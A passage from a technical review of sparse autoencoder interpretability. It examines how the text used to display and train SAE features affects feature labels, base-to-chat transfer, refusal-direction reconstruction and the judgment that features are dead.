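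The remaining features needed more than a few words. Ma and colleagues took 248 of them and had the language model Gemini 3 Pro guess what pattern each one detected. The model then wrote ordinary text that contained the pattern, and it paraphrased reasoning traces to remove the pattern. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on the traces, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to textbook phrases such as "We are given".

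There is a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up such cues. Ma and colleagues model the activation on a trace as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector $g$ is random variation spread over $k-1$ other directions, and it represents the many ways of wording and arranging the same reasoning. In this model a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes those that are smaller than that. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a cue of size 1 shrinks to 0.75. If $b = 1$ and the variation covers 100 directions, a typical component is only about 0.1 and disappears. Their bound implies that at most 1.4% of the variation's squared length survives on average. Real SAE training is more complicated, but the model shows how an SAE could learn a feature for "wait" and none for the reasoning around it.

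The results don't show that the models lack internal representations of reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested only single features, chosen for how differently they activate across corpora, and reasoning might involve many features at once. Their standard is also strict, and such a persistent search for counterexamples might lead them to reject some labels that nobody disputes.

A narrow source can make a general feature look specialised. If the display corpus contained only reasoning traces, every top example for a "wait" feature would be a passage of reasoning. If the examples came from the Pile, some would probably be about people waiting for a bus.

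### Code

Code has brackets, indentation, keywords and variable names that are rare in prose. Some ordinary words, such as "return", "class" and "import", also have special meanings in code. Features that respond to any of these should get much better examples from code than from web pages.

Direct comparisons of SAE features on code and prose are scarce. Apart from van der Ben and colleagues' work with GitHub code, the closest evidence comes from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs released by the team that makes the Qwen models. The team recorded which features fired on the last token of each problem in a benchmark, and combined them into a set $F(D)$ for the whole benchmark. The overlap between two benchmarks is

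$$overlap(D_1, D_2) = \frac{|F(D_1) \cap F(D_2)|}{|F(D_1)|}$$

Three code benchmarks formed a cluster with high feature overlap. In mathematics, one set of competition problems covered 63% of the features from one set of school problems, while the school problems covered only 10% of the features from the competition problems.

This suggests that code problems activate a partly separate group of features. But the method uses only the last token of each problem, so it misses much of what makes code distinctive, such as brackets and indentation in the middle of a program. It also counts a feature that fires once as much as one that fires on every problem, and a benchmark with more problems has more chances to collect features.

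An example from code may show a feature responding to prose, since programs contain prose in their comments and in the text they print. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) amplified language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B. When they amplified the German features, the model wrote a Python program with English keywords and a printed message in German. A German feature could plausibly have programs among its top examples, and a reader who saw several might mistake it for a Python feature.

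### Text in many languages

Multilingual text adds scripts, grammatical endings and words that an English corpus rarely contains. It also makes comparisons harder, because texts in different languages usually differ in subject too. If the Thai text is news and the French text is fiction, a feature that fires only on the Thai text could be responding to news rather than to Thai.

Researchers often compare languages using parallel text, in which every language has a translation of the same sentences. *DEPART* (2026), a study of why language models do better in some languages than in others, uses FLORES-200, a set of professional translations into 200 languages. The study uses parallel text because its measure of how similarly a model represents two languages would otherwise mix differences in language with differences in content. But FLORES-200's sentences come from news and encyclopedia articles,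 so it is a poor source of examples of slang, dialogue or code.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used ten of the FLORES-200 languages to search existing SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For feature $s$ and language $L$ they computed

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's average activation on text in $L$ and $\gamma_s^L$ is its average over the other nine languages. One hundred sentences per language were enough to find features with high values. In most languages a single feature stood well above the rest. When Deng and colleagues removed the top two features for a language from the model's activations, predictions got much worse in that language and changed far less in the others.

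These features respond to context as well as to individual words. The researchers had GPT-4o write sentences that ended in a noun, then swapped the noun for its equivalent in another language. When the sentence began in Spanish, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish features more, and the features for their own languages less, than they did on their own. The effect was stronger for French. A list of examples for a Spanish feature can therefore contain marked French words, which would puzzle anyone who looked only at those words.

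A feature can also look specific to one language because a related language is missing from the corpus. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. Someone whose display corpus had French but no Spanish would probably label such a feature "French".

Andrylie and colleagues used a measure based on how often features fire rather than how strongly. They computed each feature's density $p^k$ on the text of each of 15 languages, divided these densities by their sum to get shares $p'^k$, and took the entropy

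$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p'^k \ln p'^k$$

This is 0 if the feature fires in only one language and $\ln 15$, or about 2.7, if it fires equally often in all of them. A feature also had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and on less than half that share of tokens in any other language. Of about two million features across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, 540 passed. Most were in the middle and later layers, whereas features common to nine or more languages were mainly in the early and middle ones. The test selects only language features that fire frequently, so a feature for one rare Thai word would fail it.

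The automatic labels for these features show how much top examples can leave out. Some labels are very specific, such as the word "Thailand" for a Thai feature, "Brazil" for a Portuguese one, and King Sejong and the Korean alphabet for two Korean ones. But a feature has to fire in 98% of a language's examples to qualify, so the Thai feature must also fire on many sentences that aren't about Thailand.

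The corpus may also have shaped the labels of two English features that seem to detect style. One label describes conversational and narrative fragments, with filler words and hesitations, and the other describes formal or factual writing. The published examples for both features come from XNLI, one of the corpus's three datasets, which includes transcribed speech full of "yeah" and "uh" as well as passages from official reports. The features may well respond more strongly to one style than to the other. But a corpus with these two kinds of English makes a contrast between speech and reports easy to see, and might hide a contrast between, say, recipes and song lyrics.

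### When one language fills the list

In an English-heavy corpus, a feature that fires in many languages can easily end up with only English examples, because English has more tokens and may also produce higher activations. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that activations in languages with less training data were 26% lower at layer 6 and 20% lower at layer 25.

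A gap of 20% can have a much larger effect at the top of the range. Suppose, for illustration, that a feature's activations on English follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, and those in other languages follow the same distribution with mean $0.8m$. The chances that a firing exceeds $a$ are

$$P_{English} = e^{-a/m}, \qquad P_{other} = e^{-a/(0.8m)}$$

Only 1 in 100,000 firings in the other languages exceed the activation level that 1 in 10,000 English firings exceed, so the 20% difference has become tenfold at that level.

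Suppose that this feature fires equally often in every language, and that 5% of the corpus isn't in English. If the activations were equally strong in every language, the chance that all 20 examples are in English would be $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. With the weaker activations and a cut-off at the level above, the chance is about 90%. The natural label would then describe an English word or phrase, even though the feature fires in every language in the corpus.

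There is evidence that features found in English text often work in other languages. *Qwen-Scope* looked for features that fire more often on toxic text than on clean text, using 4,000 examples in each of 13 languages. It then used the English features, unchanged, to detect toxic text in the other languages. This worked well for several European languages, including Russian and French, but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Activation examples drawn only from English text would not show where a feature works in other languages or where it fails.

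But models also use different features for the same content in different languages. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, trained SAEs on Wikipedia articles in many languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active features on the last token of each version. With a standard SAE, the English and German versions shared only about 2.5 of the eight on average, and the French and Spanish versions shared 4.4. Some of the mismatch may come from word order, since a translation can end on a different word. Muchane and colleagues also describe separate features for the full stop in English and in French, which could explain some of the rest.

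Their own design, which places narrow features under broader ones, raised the overlap to 3.3 for English and German and 5.1 for French and Spanish. It also produced a broad feature for marriage whose strongest examples include the Hindi word "Shaadi" and the Serbian word "svadba", but both appear as titles of films or television programmes in English passages. Foreign words among the top examples suggest that a feature is multilingual, but they don't show how it responds to a whole passage of Hindi or Serbian.

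Languages other than English can also dominate a feature's top examples. Andrylie and colleagues found a feature that was specific to Japanese by their frequency measure but also fired strongly on parts of Bulgarian words. A Turkish feature fired on verb endings common in Romance languages. They warn that labels based on top examples may favour whichever language activates a feature most strongly, even if the feature fires far more often in another. This may explain why, in their detection and fuzzing tests, predictions that a feature would fire were right 85% of the time but covered only 64% of the cases in which it did. They attribute the missed cases to weaker activations, often in languages missing from the top examples.

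## Does the text on a dashboard match the text the autoencoder was trained on?

The text on a dashboard often doesn't match the text the autoencoder was trained on, and for several of the largest public releases, nobody outside the company could make it match. A language or style of writing can be missing from a feature's examples because the display corpus lacks it or because the SAE's training text lacked it. These two gaps look much the same on a dashboard, but adding display text fixes only the first.

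### Training text and display text in five releases

Most researchers download an SAE from a large public collection instead of training their own, and read its features on Neuronpedia. Gemma Scope was an early collection. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) extended it to Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) covered every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Alibaba's Qwen models have two collections. *Qwen-Scope* is mostly for base models, and the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, trained by He and colleagues, are for the instruction-tuned (chat) versions.

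The table lists the settings that matter for activation examples. The display settings come from feature pages on Neuronpedia, and the rest come mainly from the papers.

| Release | SAE training corpus | Display corpus | Context length | Special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Text like Gemma 1's pretraining data (proprietary) | The Pile without copyrighted text, in passages of 128 tokens | 1,024 in evaluation | Drops BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens |
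| Gemma Scope 2 | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data (proprietary), then chats for the chat models | For chat models: LMSYS and oasst1 chats, in passages of 512 tokens | 1,024 in evaluation | Masks start, end and padding tokens in evaluation |
| Llama Scope | SlimPajama (public) | SlimPajama, in passages of 128 tokens | 1,024 in training | Adds a BOS token, then drops its activations and those of the end token |
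| Qwen-Scope | In-house pretraining data (proprietary) | Not stated in the paper | Not stated | Drops activations of extreme size, often on the first token |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | FineWeb-Edu (public) | Not stated in the paper | 1,024 in evaluation | No rule stated |

Llama Scope comes closest to a match. Its autoencoders were trained on SlimPajama, a public mixture of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and forum posts, in its original proportions. Neuronpedia draws the display text from the same corpus, but the dashboards use only 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million of the corpus's 627 billion tokens. A concept that appears once in every 10 million tokens has about a 73% chance of being absent from a random sample of that size. The passages are also an eighth as long as those used in training, which can change the activations.

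For Gemma Scope, the training text and the dashboard text differ. Lieberum and colleagues trained the base-model SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data, and they note that the Pile is a different dataset. Neuronpedia displays the features on the Pile. For one SAE on the 2B model, it lists 36,864 passages, or about 4.7 million tokens. A second field on the same page, labelled just "Dataset" and placed next to the SAE's width and context size, also gives the Pile as its value, so a visitor could easily conclude that the SAE was trained on the Pile too.

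The mismatch is larger for Gemma Scope's chat-model SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on the same pretraining documents, each wrapped in Gemma's chat template as if a user had pasted it in. Neuronpedia also uses text from the Pile to display one of these SAEs, for the 9B chat model. The model is meant mainly to answer users, but neither the SAE's training text nor its display text consisted of users' questions and the model's answers.

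Gemma Scope 2 changed both the training text and the dashboard text for chat models. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE trained on a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model. For the fine-tuning text, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from oasst1, an open collection of assistant conversations, and had the Gemma models write the replies. Neuronpedia lists 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from the same two collections for each of two chat models, a 27B and a 12B. That is about 122 million tokens per model, almost 40 times as many as the Llama Scope dashboards use. The entries don't specify whether the displayed replies come from Gemma or from the original collections, so the prompts may match the training text better than the replies do.

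The Qwen collections are harder to assess. *Qwen-Scope* describes its SAEs' training text only as sampled from in-house pretraining data. Neuronpedia hosts the collection, and anyone can run the SAEs on public text, but nobody outside Alibaba can check how closely that text matches the training text. The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs were trained on a public corpus, so anyone could build a matching display corpus, but the dashboard would then be full of educational prose even though the model is a chat model.

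He, Wang and colleagues, who made the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, list the training data of Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope as proprietary. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were also trained on proprietary text. Outsiders can approximate such a corpus with public web text, but they can't know which parts they have over- or underrepresented. SAEDashboard doesn't solve this problem, because it uses whatever dataset its user supplies.

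### What happens when the texts differ

An SAE has no way to signal that a passage is unfamiliar. It rebuilds the activation vector from the features it has, and whatever they can't reproduce is left over as error. Researchers often measure this error with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU),

$$FVU = \frac{E\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{E\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector and $E$ is the average over tokens. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the average.

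Consider an invented chat model that represents "I should refuse this" as a direction $r$ of length 1. Its SAE saw only web pages during training and has no feature for refusal. The nearest feature has the direction $d$ and responds to mentions of violence. The cosine similarity between $r$ and $d$ is 0.6. On a token just before a refusal, the activation vector is $x = 5r$. The best the SAE can do with this one feature is to give it an activation of $5 \times 0.6 = 3$, which leaves a squared error of

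$$\|5r - 3d\|^2 = 25 - 9 = 16$$

or 64% of the vector's squared length. In general, a single feature with cosine similarity $c$ to the target leaves at least $1 - c^2$ of the squared length unexplained.

A dashboard built from web pages would show this feature firing on reports of bombings and wars, while one built from chats would also show it firing on the tokens before refusals. If those chats contained many refusals and few other mentions of violence, all the top examples could be refusals, and "refusal" would seem a natural label. The feature would really be firing on those tokens, but in place of a feature that the SAE never learned. The reconstruction error on those tokens could hint at this, but dashboards don't usually show it.

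In the reverse case, a feature exists but the display corpus has no examples of its concept, and running other text through the model is a simple way to supply them. This is probably true of many of the Gemma features that never fired on RedPajama-v2 in Paulo and colleagues' test.

More display text can't help if the concept was missing from the SAE's training corpus, because the encoder may have no row of weights for it. The training objective explains why. The Gemma Scope SAEs minimise

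$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

where $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. Suppose a concept occurs on a share $p$ of the training tokens, and a feature of its own would reduce the squared error on those tokens by $\Delta$ at the cost of one more active feature. The average loss then falls by

$$p\,(\Delta - \lambda)$$

Let $\lambda$ be 1. A refusal feature that removes the whole error of 16 is worth $15p$, or 0.000015 if refusals occur on one in a million tokens of web text. A concept with $\Delta = 2$ and a frequency of one in a thousand is worth 0.001, about 67 times as much. With a limited number of features, the SAE will tend to learn the second concept and not the first. In a chat corpus where refusals occur on one token in a thousand, the refusal feature would be worth 0.015, well above the second concept's 0.001.

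Templeton and colleagues found that the chance of a concept having its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data, and that capturing rarer concepts took larger SAEs. But if a concept never occurs in the training corpus, $p$ is zero and learning the concept would not lower the training loss, however large the SAE is. The concept might still get a usable feature if something in the corpus has a very similar direction.

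### Base-model SAEs on chat models

Several teams have tested whether an SAE trained on a base model and ordinary web text also works for the chat model, which would make training a second SAE unnecessary. They replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction partway through the computation and measured how much the model's next-token prediction loss increased. This increase is often called the delta loss.

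In early tests that Lieberum and colleagues cite as background to their own, researchers used the Pile to train separate SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. When they applied each SAE to the other version of its model, the Mistral and Qwen SAEs worked almost as well as the ones trained for that version. On Mistral's chat model, the base SAE gave nearly the same prediction loss as the chat SAE, though it used more features per token.

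The Gemma SAEs didn't transfer. The weights of Gemma's base and chat versions differ by an unusual amount, which probably explains the failure.

These results left out activation vectors of extreme length (norm), which made up between 0.05% and 0.22% of tokens, depending on the model. In the base Qwen model and both Gemma models, they were all BOS tokens. In Mistral, they also included newlines. When SAEs were moved between the base and chat versions of a model, they reconstructed these vectors badly enough to disrupt the rest of the computation. Fine-tuning the base Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations made it about as good as a chat SAE trained on 800 million, with the extreme tokens included. The researchers didn't check whether its features were as easy to interpret.

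"Loss recovered", a common metric for such results, also makes them look better than they are. It compares the model's loss with an SAE inserted to its loss with the whole activation vector replaced by zeros. For the Mistral chat model, the normal loss was 1.70 and the loss with zeros was 10.37. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.13 would score 95%, even though an increase of 0.43 is large for a language model. The metric still allows a comparison between the base and chat SAEs, but a high percentage alone doesn't mean that the increase in loss is small.

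The main tests used the Pile for both training and evaluation, so they varied the model but not the text. A small additional test ran both SAEs on conversations in which the Mistral chat model answered about 50 instructions. Both SAEs reconstructed the activations less well than on the Pile, and the base SAE again did about as well as the chat SAE, so in this test changing the text affected reconstruction more than changing the model did.

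Lieberum and colleagues found a similar result on a larger model. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies to prompts from Google's fine-tuning data, then reconstructed its activations with base-model SAEs and with SAEs made for the chat model. The base-model SAEs raised the prediction loss only slightly more than the chat-model SAEs did, but their FVU was noticeably worse.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features fire, and also adds some chat-specific features that have little influence on the next token. An SAE that missed those features would have a worse FVU but almost the same prediction loss. If this is right, an SAE could have a good prediction loss and still miss the features that someone studying the chat model wants to see. The comparison also can't show what training on conversations would have added, because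 both sets of SAEs were trained on pretraining documents.

For Llama Scope, He, Shu and colleagues changed both the model and the text. They inserted the base-model SAEs into the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and ran it on 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Only the last-layer SAEs did clearly worse. At layer 15, an SAE with 128,000 features raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model but by only 0.090 in the chat model. The researchers don't conclude that the SAE suits the chat model better, because they think predictions on this kind of text are less sensitive to errors in the activations.

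Even for a single model, how well an SAE performs depends on the kind of document. Lieberum and colleagues measured the delta loss of the Gemma Scope SAEs on separate parts of the Pile. The SAEs did best on DeepMind Mathematics, possibly because its text is so formulaic, and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspect the Europarl result reflects Gemma 1's mostly English pretraining text. On a Pile dashboard for these SAEs, the features shown on a Europarl passage therefore account for less of what the model is doing than those shown on an English web page, although the two passages look equally authoritative.

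### Separating the text from the model

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of the text from that of the model. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama. They then measured the FVU for the base model on SlimPajama, the base model on LMSYS chats, and the chat model on the same chats.

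Moving from SlimPajama to chats raised the FVU by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. The overall loss of quality was between 5 and 10% across all models and layers. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on chat models and chats. That figure may understate the benefit of matching, since the chat SAEs were trained on half a billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base SAEs.

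Most of the degradation came from the change of text, which agrees with the small Mistral test. The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little degradation in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the pretraining data of Qwen's base models. That would explain why the base and chat models have similar activations, but it less obviously explains why changing the text had little effect, because the Qwen SAEs were trained on SlimPajama like all the others.

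Good reconstruction doesn't mean that the same features fire. Galichin and colleagues ran identical SlimPajama text through the base and chat versions of each model and selected the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For each of these tokens, they measured feature overlap as Karne did, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. These SAEs keep 100 features active per token, so an overlap of 0.1 means the two versions shared about 18 of them, and 0.5 means they shared about 67. Galichin and colleagues call this "feature drift", meaning that fine-tuning reuses the same features but changes when they fire.

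Drift creates a mismatch whatever the corpus. If a dashboard uses activations from the base model, some marked tokens may not activate the feature in the chat model, even in the same passage. A researcher who uses a base SAE on a chat model should therefore rebuild the examples with the chat model's activations rather than rely on the published examples.

Some of the apparent drift may be reconstruction noise. On the same selected tokens, the researchers computed

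$$ER = \frac{\|x_{chat} - SAE(x_{chat})\|^2}{\|x_{chat} - x_{base}\|^2}$$

which compares the SAE's error with the difference between the two models, averaged over tokens. The values ran from 0.3 to 0.7. Any value below 1 shows that the SAE captures something of what changed. But at 0.7 the error is nearly as large as the change itself, so not every feature that switched on or off is necessarily a sign of fine-tuning.

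### A concept that transferred badly

Refusal is a useful test because researchers can locate it without an SAE. They give a chat model harmful and harmless instructions, record the activation vector on the last token before the reply, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \bar{x}_{harmful} - \bar{x}_{harmless}$$

This "refusal direction" is a reconstruction target for the SAE. If the SAE has learned the relevant concepts, it should be able to reconstruct $r$ accurately from a few features.

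A 2024 experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat tested the effect of the SAE's training text. The researchers trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same middle layer, with 400 million tokens and identical settings. The researchers also wrapped the Pile documents in the model's chat format so that the template tokens wouldn't be new to either SAE.

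On ordinary measures, each SAE did better on its own kind of text:

| SAE training corpus | Text used for the test | Active features per token | FVU | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 57 | 18.8% | 0.390 |
| The Pile | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 75 | 24.6% | 0.502 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | The Pile | 71 | 25.9% | 0.616 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 19.2% | 0.280 |

The figures in each row come from only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens. They suggest the Pile SAE was somewhat worse on chats but still usable. It left about a quarter of the variance unexplained, compared with just under a fifth for the chat SAE, and it used 18 more features per token.

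The gap was much wider for refusal. The researchers passed the harmful and harmless activations through each SAE, recomputed the difference between the averages, and compared the result $\hat{r}$ with the original direction. They used cosine similarity and the relative error

$$\frac{\|r - \hat{r}\|^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

The chat-trained SAE was clearly better on both. To test how many features each SAE needed to approximate $r$, the researchers ranked the features by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless instructions, took the top $k$, and found the weighted sum of their directions that came closest to $r$. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the chat-trained SAE.

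They then read the top examples for the three most important features in each SAE, drawing them from about 4 million tokens of LMSYS chats. Two of the chat-trained SAE's features fired on the template tokens at the end of harmful requests, and the third fired at the end of harmless ones. The Pile SAE also had a feature for the end of harmless requests. But its top feature often fired at the end of the assistant's answers, and its second fired on newlines, often in text about chemistry.

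Since the display text was the same, the display corpus can't explain the difference. The researchers even used the text most favourable to finding a refusal feature in the Pile SAE, but no clean one appeared among the top three. The Pile feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. It often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", whereas the chat-trained feature fired mainly after the whole request. The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than other text about harm, so the SAE was unlikely to learn a feature for them.

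To find out whether the text or the model mattered more, they trained two more SAEs for the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, one on the Pile and one on LMSYS chats. They then compared all four SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed this direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, and its closest single feature was also nearer to the direction. Even a chat-model SAE trained only on users' instructions, about 100 million tokens with no replies, reconstructed the direction better than that Pile SAE.

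This fits the idea of feature drift surprisingly well. An SAE trained only on the base model's activations can't have learned a feature that fine-tuning created, so the base model must already contain a direction close to the one the chat model uses for refusal. The Pile SAE for the chat model didn't learn the refusal direction because its training text rarely activated it.

The experiment used one small model and one SAE for each combination of model and text, so some of the difference could be luck. A Pile SAE with a million features might also have had features for harmful requests. But Galichin and colleagues found a similar weakness in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that had twice as many features and five times as much training text. They picked the 64 features whose activations rose most on harmful instructions in the chat model. The best weighted sum of those features had a cosine similarity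 of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, leaving 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. With eight features, the similarity was 0.30.

When Galichin and colleagues picked the features using the base model's activations instead, 64 features reached a similarity of 0.34, and only five features appeared on both lists. Someone who looked for refusal features by running harmful requests through the base model would therefore have found mostly the wrong ones. They didn't repeat this test with an SAE trained on chats, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining error came from SlimPajama.

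### Why the averages look fine

The refusal results don't contradict the good transfer results, because an average over tokens gives almost no weight to a rare concept. Suppose an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained on ordinary tokens, and all of it on the one token in 10,000 where the model represents a certain concept. If the variance is similar on both kinds of token, the overall figure is

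$$0.9999 \times 0.20 + 0.0001 \times 1 = 0.20008$$

The SAE has missed the concept completely, yet its FVU has risen only from 20% to 20.008%, a change no ordinary evaluation would detect. The increase in prediction loss is also hard to detect, because a concept that matters on one token in 10,000 contributes just as little to the average loss.

The good transfer results are still useful for interpreting common features, such as those for grammar, widely discussed subjects or programming syntax. An SAE trained on web text will probably have such features, and new display text from the chat model can show how they behave there. A low FVU is weak evidence that the SAE captures refusals, jailbreaks or an assistant's statements about itself, because these are rare in web text.

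A researcher who can't find a feature for such a concept can use the refusal method to tell a missing feature from missing examples. The method compares average activations on two sets of passages, one with the concept and one without. If a few features reproduce most of the difference, the SAE has captured the concept and the display corpus lacked examples of it. If most of the difference ends up in the reconstruction error, the researcher needs a wider SAE or one trained on more suitable text. The method can only test for concepts the researcher already has in mind.

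Fine-tuning an existing SAE on chats takes less compute than training a new one, and McDougall and colleagues chose it for Gemma Scope 2. Unless they note otherwise, their evaluations use text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, so they don't show how much the fine-tuning improved features for rare chat behaviour. The chat SAEs also start with features learned from pretraining text. Some of these may survive fine-tuning but rarely fire on the chats that Neuronpedia displays, so a working feature for an obscure kind of document could look dead on those dashboards.

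## Is a feature dead or dense, or does the corpus only make it look so?

If a feature's dashboard has no activation examples, either no realistic input can make the feature fire, or the display corpus didn't contain the text that would. A scan that finds nothing can't distinguish these cases. It only puts an upper bound on how often the feature fires on similar text, and that bound is often higher than the word "dead" suggests. The word "dense" is ambiguous too, because the feature may fire on many tokens in any text, or only in one kind of text that makes up most of the corpus.

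### What a scan without firings rules out

Suppose a feature fires on a share $p$ of the tokens in text like the display corpus, and a researcher scans $N$ tokens. The expected number of firings is $pN$. If each token's firing is independent of the others, the chance of seeing none at all is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

Neuronpedia's dashboards for Gemma Scope draw on about 3.1 million tokens in some cases and 4.72 million in others. The table compares these scans with larger ones for a feature that fires on 1 token in 10 million. Its last column assumes that the feature fires in bursts of five instead of independently.

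| Tokens scanned | Expected firings | Chance of none, independent firings | Chance of none, bursts of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million | 0.3 | 73% | 94% |
| 4.72 million | 0.5 | 62% | 91% |
| 10 million | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 122 million | 12 | under 0.001% | 9% |
| 200 million | 20 | almost zero | 2% |

A scan of 4.72 million tokens will therefore miss this feature more often than not, and a scan of 10 million will miss it more than a third of the time. One firing is also not enough to explain the feature. Finding 20 examples takes 200 million tokens on average.

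The same formula shows what an empty scan does establish. Setting $e^{-pN}$ equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a feature doesn't fire in 10 million tokens, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that its firing rate $p$ is below about 3 in 10 million, because at any higher rate the feature would fire at least once in more than 95% of scans of that size. A feature at this limit would still fire about 190,000 times in the 627 billion tokens of SlimPajama.

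These figures assume that firings occur independently, but most subjects appear in clusters. An article about Byzantine coins may activate a coin feature dozens of times, while the next 100,000 documents don't activate it. If firings come in bursts averaging $b$ firings each, the expected number of bursts is only $pN/b$, so the chance of seeing no firings rises to about $e^{-pN/b}$ and the 95% limit rises to $3b/N$. With bursts of five, the 95% limit after a scan of 10 million tokens with no firings is 15 in 10 million, and collecting 20 separate bursts requires a billion tokens.

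For a feature tied to a subject, the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens. The larger Neuronpedia scan has 36,864 passages, so it covers at most 36,864 documents. If a subject appears in one document in 100,000, the scan has at least a 69% chance of missing it, no matter how often the feature fires in documents on that subject.

Some direct evidence shows that features fire in bursts, though it comes from dense features. Sun and colleagues measured the average length of an unbroken run of firings and divided it by the length expected if firings were independent. For a feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, that expected length is $1/(1-p)$, or 1.25 tokens when $p$ is 20%. Some features in Gemma 2's middle layers fire on long stretches of consecutive tokens. Rare features about a particular subject probably cluster too, since related words tend to appear close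 together.

### The 10-million-token rule

A feature is usually counted as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. This cut-off dates from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues used it for Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues adopted it a few weeks later, crediting them. Both teams used it to calculate the shares of dead features they reported, which range from 2% to 90%.

The rule specifies how many tokens to use but not which corpus, and the corpus can matter a great deal. In the test by Paulo and colleagues, which used 10 million tokens from each corpus, switching from RedPajama-v2 to the Pile cut the share of dead features from 15% to 1%.

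Gao and colleagues also used the rule during training, where it has a different job. When a feature hasn't fired for 10 million training tokens, their method tries to repair it. It takes the SAE's reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and has a group of dead features, typically 512, produce an approximation $\hat{e}$ of that error. The training loss becomes

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

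with $\alpha$ usually set to 1/32. The second term gives silent features a reason to change, which the first term alone can't do, because a feature that never fires has no effect on $\hat{x}$. Together with a better starting point for the encoder's weights, this removed most of the dead features.

A false alarm matters less here than on a dashboard, where it may lead someone to dismiss a working feature, but it can still do harm. If a feature fires once in 10 million tokens on average, and its firings are independent, 37% of the gaps between them will be longer than 10 million tokens. Once a gap passes that length, the extra loss pushes the feature towards whatever the SAE currently reconstructs badly, and possibly away from its rare concept. Gao and colleagues note that 1 in 10 million is, in a sense, the minimum density for features trained this way, although the small weight on the extra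 term may let some fall lower. The rule can therefore affect which features an SAE has, as well as which ones researchers count as dead.

The rule also becomes stricter as SAEs grow. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, whatever the SAE's size. If those firings were spread evenly, each feature would fire fewer than 2,900 times in 10 million tokens in the SAE with one million features, and fewer than 90 times in the one with 34 million. Since some features fire far less often than the average, a fixed sample should miss more working features in the larger SAE. This could account for part of the rise in dead features from 2% to 65%, but measuring how much would take a larger scan. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features, which suggests they saw them mainly as a training problem.

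Gao and colleagues found no clear gap between dead features and rare ones. Over 15 million tokens, the logarithms of their features' densities roughly followed a bell curve with a single peak, so any cut-off in the lower tail divides features that differ only slightly. The exact cut-off therefore matters more than it would if dead features formed a separate group.

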